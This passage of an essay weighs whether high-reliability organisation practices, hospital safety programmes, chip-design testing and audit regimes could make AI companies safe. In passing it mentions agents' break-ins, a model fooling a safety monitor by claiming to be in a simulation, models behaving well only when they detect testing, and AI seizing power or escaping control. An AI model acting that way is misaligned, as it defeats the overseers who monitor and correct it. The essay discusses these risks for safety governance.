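Truman's death and complication rates also improved compared with those of other VA hospitals. As at Nationwide, these rates are better evidence than the incident reports, and here there was a comparison group. The improvement began immediately, which is surprising if the programme works by slowly changing a culture. Truman had already started team training in 2015, which may explain the early improvement.

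The VA then extended the programme to 18 hospitals in 2019. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared them with 121 other VA sites. The first 18 improved more in how openly staff dealt with errors. Their scores for just culture rose slightly while those elsewhere fell, and they reported more events. According to Morales and colleagues, the less serious kinds of harm increased slightly at the first 18 and decreased elsewhere, as one might expect if reporting had improved. Serious safety events did not differ significantly between the two groups.

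This is the largest comparison so far, and its result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that a better safety culture would quickly prevent the worst errors. But the VA had chosen the first 18 hospitals because they were readier than the rest, with better safety performance and more committed leaders, so they may have had less room to improve. The other sites were also an imperfect control group, because 54 of them started the same programme in 2020 and the remaining 67 in 2021.

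Serious events are also so rare that a real improvement is easy to miss. At the starting rate that Lyren and colleagues recorded, 0.77 per 10,000 patient days, a hospital with 100,000 patient days a year would average about eight serious events a year. If the rate fell by a third, it would average about five. But if these events are independent, a hospital that had not improved would still have five or fewer in about one year out of five, by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size, researchers would need roughly 1.6 million patient days before the change and as many after it, which would take this hospital about sixteen years each.

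Eighteen hospitals of that size would provide just about enough data in a year, but only if the comparison hospitals stayed the same. If they were improving too, the difference would be smaller and much harder to detect. In 2019 the Evidence Synthesis Program suggested keeping some VA hospitals on a waiting list so that researchers could compare them with the hospitals that went first. Because all 139 sites had started by 2021, the VA had only a year or two to make that comparison.

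## Whether the comparison with AI companies holds

The case for copying HROs needs four things to be true:

1. HROs are safe because of their practices.
2. Other organisations can copy those practices and become safer as a result.
3. AI development is similar enough to the work of an HRO for the practices to help there.
4. AI companies would keep to the practices while competing with each other.

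The Berkeley studies made it plausible that HROs owe their safety to their practices, but did not prove it. There is also some evidence that standards slip in the HROs' own industries. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 33 studies on the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a breach of safety norms because nothing bad has yet followed from it. The review found this in all five industries it covered: oil and gas, rail, healthcare, nuclear power and aviation. Since researchers found many of their model HROs in nuclear power and aviation, either HRO practices do not reliably prevent the normalisation of deviance or many organisations in those industries never had them.

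The hospital results suggest that other organisations can copy the practices, but that the benefits are uncertain. These organisations risk copying only the outward form. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people may carry out risk management for its own sake, without reducing risk. A hospital could hold a safety meeting at the start of every shift without staff ever raising a problem. Raemon similarly thought AI companies had to change their culture as well as their procedures, because staff who care only about the letter of a rule will cut corners.

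Most of the disagreement about AI companies, though, is over whether their work is similar enough and whether they would keep the practices up.

### Hospitals, laboratories and chip designers

An HRO usually finds out quickly when it has made a mistake. In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, the 2023 follow-up, Raemon noted that hospitals have clear feedback loops and that nobody there wants to kill a patient, whereas AI could fail in ways that are murkier and more catastrophic. If hospitals needed years of data to tell whether they had become safer, an AI company trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened will find that even harder to tell.

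The contrast is smaller for agents, because they leave records that a company can search, as Anthropic did to find the break-ins. Companies get much worse feedback on other questions, such as whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

Raemon suggested biology laboratories as a better comparison, particularly those doing gain-of-function research, which can involve making a virus more dangerous to study it. Like AI researchers, their staff are trying to discover something new, and an accident could harm people far away. A former laboratory worker told Raemon that there was plenty of regulation, but that staff generally did as little safety work as they could get away with, and managers argued for the lowest safety classification they could. Other biologists said that some rules were excessive, such as one requiring people to wash their hands for 15 minutes,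 so staff saw the rules as a way for the institution to protect itself. Raemon thought AI companies would need rules that their own researchers considered correct, because researchers would learn to ignore rules they disagreed with. The biologists' accounts are hearsay from a few people, but AI researchers will recognise the pressure to get results.

A commenter on the follow-up proposed comparing AI companies with chip design and self-driving car companies instead. The commenter had worked in these industries for many years and helped invent some of their testing methods. These companies build new products in stages, and a failed project can cost billions of dollars. Many have a separate team, often larger than the design team, that tries to find as many important faults as possible before release. This team maintains a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe enough for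 a particular use. A self-driving car might at first operate only in certain areas, weather and hours, and the company relaxes those limits as the evidence improves. Senior managers, including the chief executive, review the evidence and decide whether to release the product, release a limited version, or wait.

Chip design seems closer to an AI company's work than landing aircraft is, and it gives the company something specific to copy. But the commenter admitted to describing a slightly idealised version, and safety is usually not a major concern in chip design. A chip company also bears much of the cost of its own faults, while an AI model's mistakes may mostly harm other people. Finally, chip designers have a specification that settles what counts as a fault, but this is much less clear for a general-purpose AI.

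### Engineering without a specification

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, focused on this problem in his February 2026 essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026). He was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had accused people worried about extinction from AI of foolishly rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages on how AI should behave in each area of use and how much error was tolerable. Byrnes had spent about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He worked on early designs and does not call himself an expert in high-reliability engineering.

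By his account, engineers in this field first establish exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts, allowing for the chance that parts will fail. Then they run tests that produce many measurements, because they would learn little from a pass alone about why the device worked. If the measurements differ from the predictions, the models have left something out. Where possible, they also test the whole device in realistic conditions, and they check every step of its construction.

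Careful staff and habits such as studying near misses help make a missile guidance system reliable, but they play a supporting role. Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles mostly describe this kind of support, so an AI company could adopt all five and still lack most of what makes such a system reliable.

Engineers building a general AI would get stuck as early as writing the specification. Byrnes imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AI that could do what Bezos did would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought to specify.

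Byrnes still thinks the methods are necessary. The probe's sensor worked the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, although nobody could test it there beforehand. Engineers can do this only if they understand a device well enough to predict how it will behave in a new environment. Byrnes expects people to face the same problem when AI systems first get a real chance to seize power permanently. He suspects that the specification would have to describe an AI's motives instead of its individual actions, and he does not know how anyone would write such a specification or test an AI against it.

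One possible answer is to specify only what an AI must not do. Byrnes replies that an AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, and that if it obeys the spirit, a long list adds nothing to "Don't do bad things." A commenter on the essay offered a more promising version, taken from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a co-author of the paper by Dulac and colleagues. In her approach, engineers decide which outcomes to avoid, then design the system to stay out of the conditions that make them possible. For example, to prevent lightning from striking a device, they make sure the device is never outside in a thunderstorm.

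With this method, Anthropic only needed to make sure that its models had no internet access during a cybersecurity test, not to predict what they would do with it. The method stops working if an AI becomes able to change such conditions itself, and it helps less when customers want the AI to have the access that makes harm possible.

Another commenter thought Byrnes was asking for too much. The commenter argued that companies could make AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, with, for example, a 99.99 percent success rate per response to a certain kind of security problem. The commenter compared this to sound car engineering, which solves a large part of the problems that cars cause, though not all of them.

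Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour and then driving it fast in cold rain. The 99.99 percent applies only to the track. The difficulty is distribution shift, a systematic difference between testing conditions and conditions of use. Byrnes thinks engineers can predict how a system will behave under the new conditions only if they understand it deeply. Kroll and colleagues are impatient with worries about hypothetical future AI, and they think existing safety science can assess today's systems. But they doubt that reliable parts are enough, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

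Even without a distribution shift, 99.99 percent reliability is not very high for an agent. If an agent takes 10,000 steps, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. Another commenter pointed out that engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. If a monitor checks every step and misses one serious error in a thousand, the chance that any get through falls to about 0.1 percent. But this assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent of the agent's. Anthropic's monitor did not meet that condition when it accepted a model's claim to be in a simulation.

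Byrnes argues that companies can't avoid the problem by improving AI gradually and correcting each model's faults before building the next. He gives the analogy of people who fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere: testing a series of slightly larger ones would not make them any safer. But trial and error has worked tolerably well so far. The incidents of 2026 exposed dangers that tests had missed, and the companies could respond because the damage was limited. HRO practices are well suited to learning from failures like these, but Byrnes worries about a failure that leaves nobody able to respond.

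### Being ready to stop

Even if the practices would help, a company has to keep following them when they slow it down. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, who had worked on large cloud systems, said that beyond about 99.9 percent, each further gain in reliability requires far greater sacrifices than the last. The company has to spend more money, give up features and make changes more slowly.

Raemon's follow-up discussed a plan that OpenAI and others had described in various forms. A company would use weaker AI to work out how to control stronger AI, increase the AI's abilities in steps, and pause if the next step looked too dangerous. Raemon thought this could work only if everyone with power in the company, including its leading engineers, saw being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

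There are several reasons to doubt that AI companies would pause if their work became dangerous. The signs of danger may be subtle, and people are slow to notice evidence that would force them to abandon a major plan. Employees who do not believe in the risk will try to get around the rules. Product staff who do not know what they would do during a pause may fear for their jobs and make it harder for managers to call one. Researchers who disagree with a pause can leave and take what they know to a less careful company. Raemon therefore wanted companies to have an explicit plan for stopping that their employees understood and supported.

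Companies have shown some willingness to slow down. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But they did this after their models had caused incidents, and a temporary slowdown is much easier than the indefinite pause Raemon had in mind.

It seemed to Raemon that people at AI companies ranked this organisational work among their top seven priorities. Raemon wanted it in the top three, because an organisation cannot really have many priorities and changing a culture takes constant attention from someone with the chief executive's backing. Raemon conceded that it was hard to make a persuasive case for this, because the view came from a decade of personal experience trying to change cultures.

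A commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that a company can have only one top priority. Any other top priority would override safe organisation too often, but a company that put safe organisation first would probably never get started. Raemon replied that a company can communicate only one top priority to its employees, but that a small leadership team can manage several.

The carriers seem to support Raemon, since their crews work fast and rarely have serious accidents. But none of the three organisations the Berkeley group first studied had to compete for customers. The Navy and the air traffic control system belonged to the government, and Pacific Gas and Electric was a regulated monopoly. These cases show that an organisation can be both safe and productive, but not that it can stay safe while a less careful rival takes its business.

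Another commenter asked about stop-work authority, which in some industries lets any employee halt work that seems unsafe. Someone replied that this was their dream for AI companies but still several steps away. This authority would make the ranking of priorities matter a little less, because a worried engineer could stop the work first and argue about the ranking afterwards.

### How standards slip

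Knowing about a danger does not keep people careful for long. One commenter on the follow-up said their wife had worked with covid and other dangerous viruses in a high-containment laboratory. Everyone there had taken about a month of safety training and passed an exam, but people still put off replacing filters and batteries when their protective suits indicated it was time, and worked through the night to finish experiments. The commenter thought they had relaxed because nothing bad had happened before. The story is second-hand, but it describes a typical case of the normalisation of deviance.

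The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had found erosion in the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights. Because those flights had returned safely, people came to see the erosion as acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in the cold. By then the burden of proof had reversed, so the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and they could not.

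Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this kind of drift and argue that all of them are at work in AI companies.

| Mechanism | Earlier disasters | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Repeated delays made NASA reluctant to postpone the launch again | Companies compete with each other, and the US competes with China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles with eroded seals had returned safely | Earlier models passed their tests and caused no catastrophe |
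| Structural secrecy, where information does not reach people who could act on it | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally instead of reporting them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach or influence the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

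If Barkett and colleagues are right, more safety procedures will not be enough, because drift can happen while everyone follows the rules. They want companies to answer every safety objection in writing, to show that each new model is safe without relying on the record of earlier ones, and to have safety staff who do not report to the managers responsible for releases.

The Berkeley group's HRO studies started with successes. Barkett and colleagues' evidence has the opposite weakness because they started with three thoroughly investigated disasters, which show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. They admit that they cannot prove that AI companies are drifting, since a company that keeps rewriting its safety policy might be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They suggest checking what prompts the revisions. A company that is learning should change its policy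 after new safety findings, while one whose standards are slipping should loosen it after a competitor's move. As far as they know, nobody has yet done this systematically.

They also accept that AI companies are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. That awareness may help less than hoped, since NASA lost Columbia in 2003, seven years after Vaughan published her book about Challenger.

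### Whether outsiders can hold companies to it

One of Raemon's commenters argued that external force, and probably only external force, creates a culture of responsibility. The commenter predicted that almost any company with highly developed risk management would be subject to government regulations. That is probably true, but it does not prove that the regulations came first, since a dangerous industry gives both governments and managers a reason to be careful. Raemon also had doubts about regulation, because senseless rules provoke a backlash and even the best rules Raemon could imagine would not make a company safe enough to build general AI.

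The 737 MAX shows how a regulator can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing's employees for much of the safety analysis, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues therefore want outside evaluators who do not depend on AI companies for access or money. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

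METR's work with Anthropic falls some way short of that. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. They had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, and the company could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that Anthropic is reliable, and taking it as reassurance would repeat NASA's mistake.

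METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. An outside reviewer can evidently disagree with the company in public, but readers cannot check most of the reviewer's reasons.

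More companies will soon have outside reviewers. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

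How much this achieves will depend on the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had set out what a rigorous audit would need. Auditors should see confidential information, including training processes and governance records, and should interview staff. They should examine the whole organisation as well as its models, disclose their financial ties, and update their findings when the systems change. Companies should not be able to shop around for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that without high standards, audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

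Cotra doubts that auditors can yet verify what matters most, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Auditors could still check more ordinary practices, such as how quickly a company reviews its test records and whether an engineer can, in practice, stop a training run without asking permission. A company would find it harder to let those practices lapse if someone outside checked them regularly and could publish the results.
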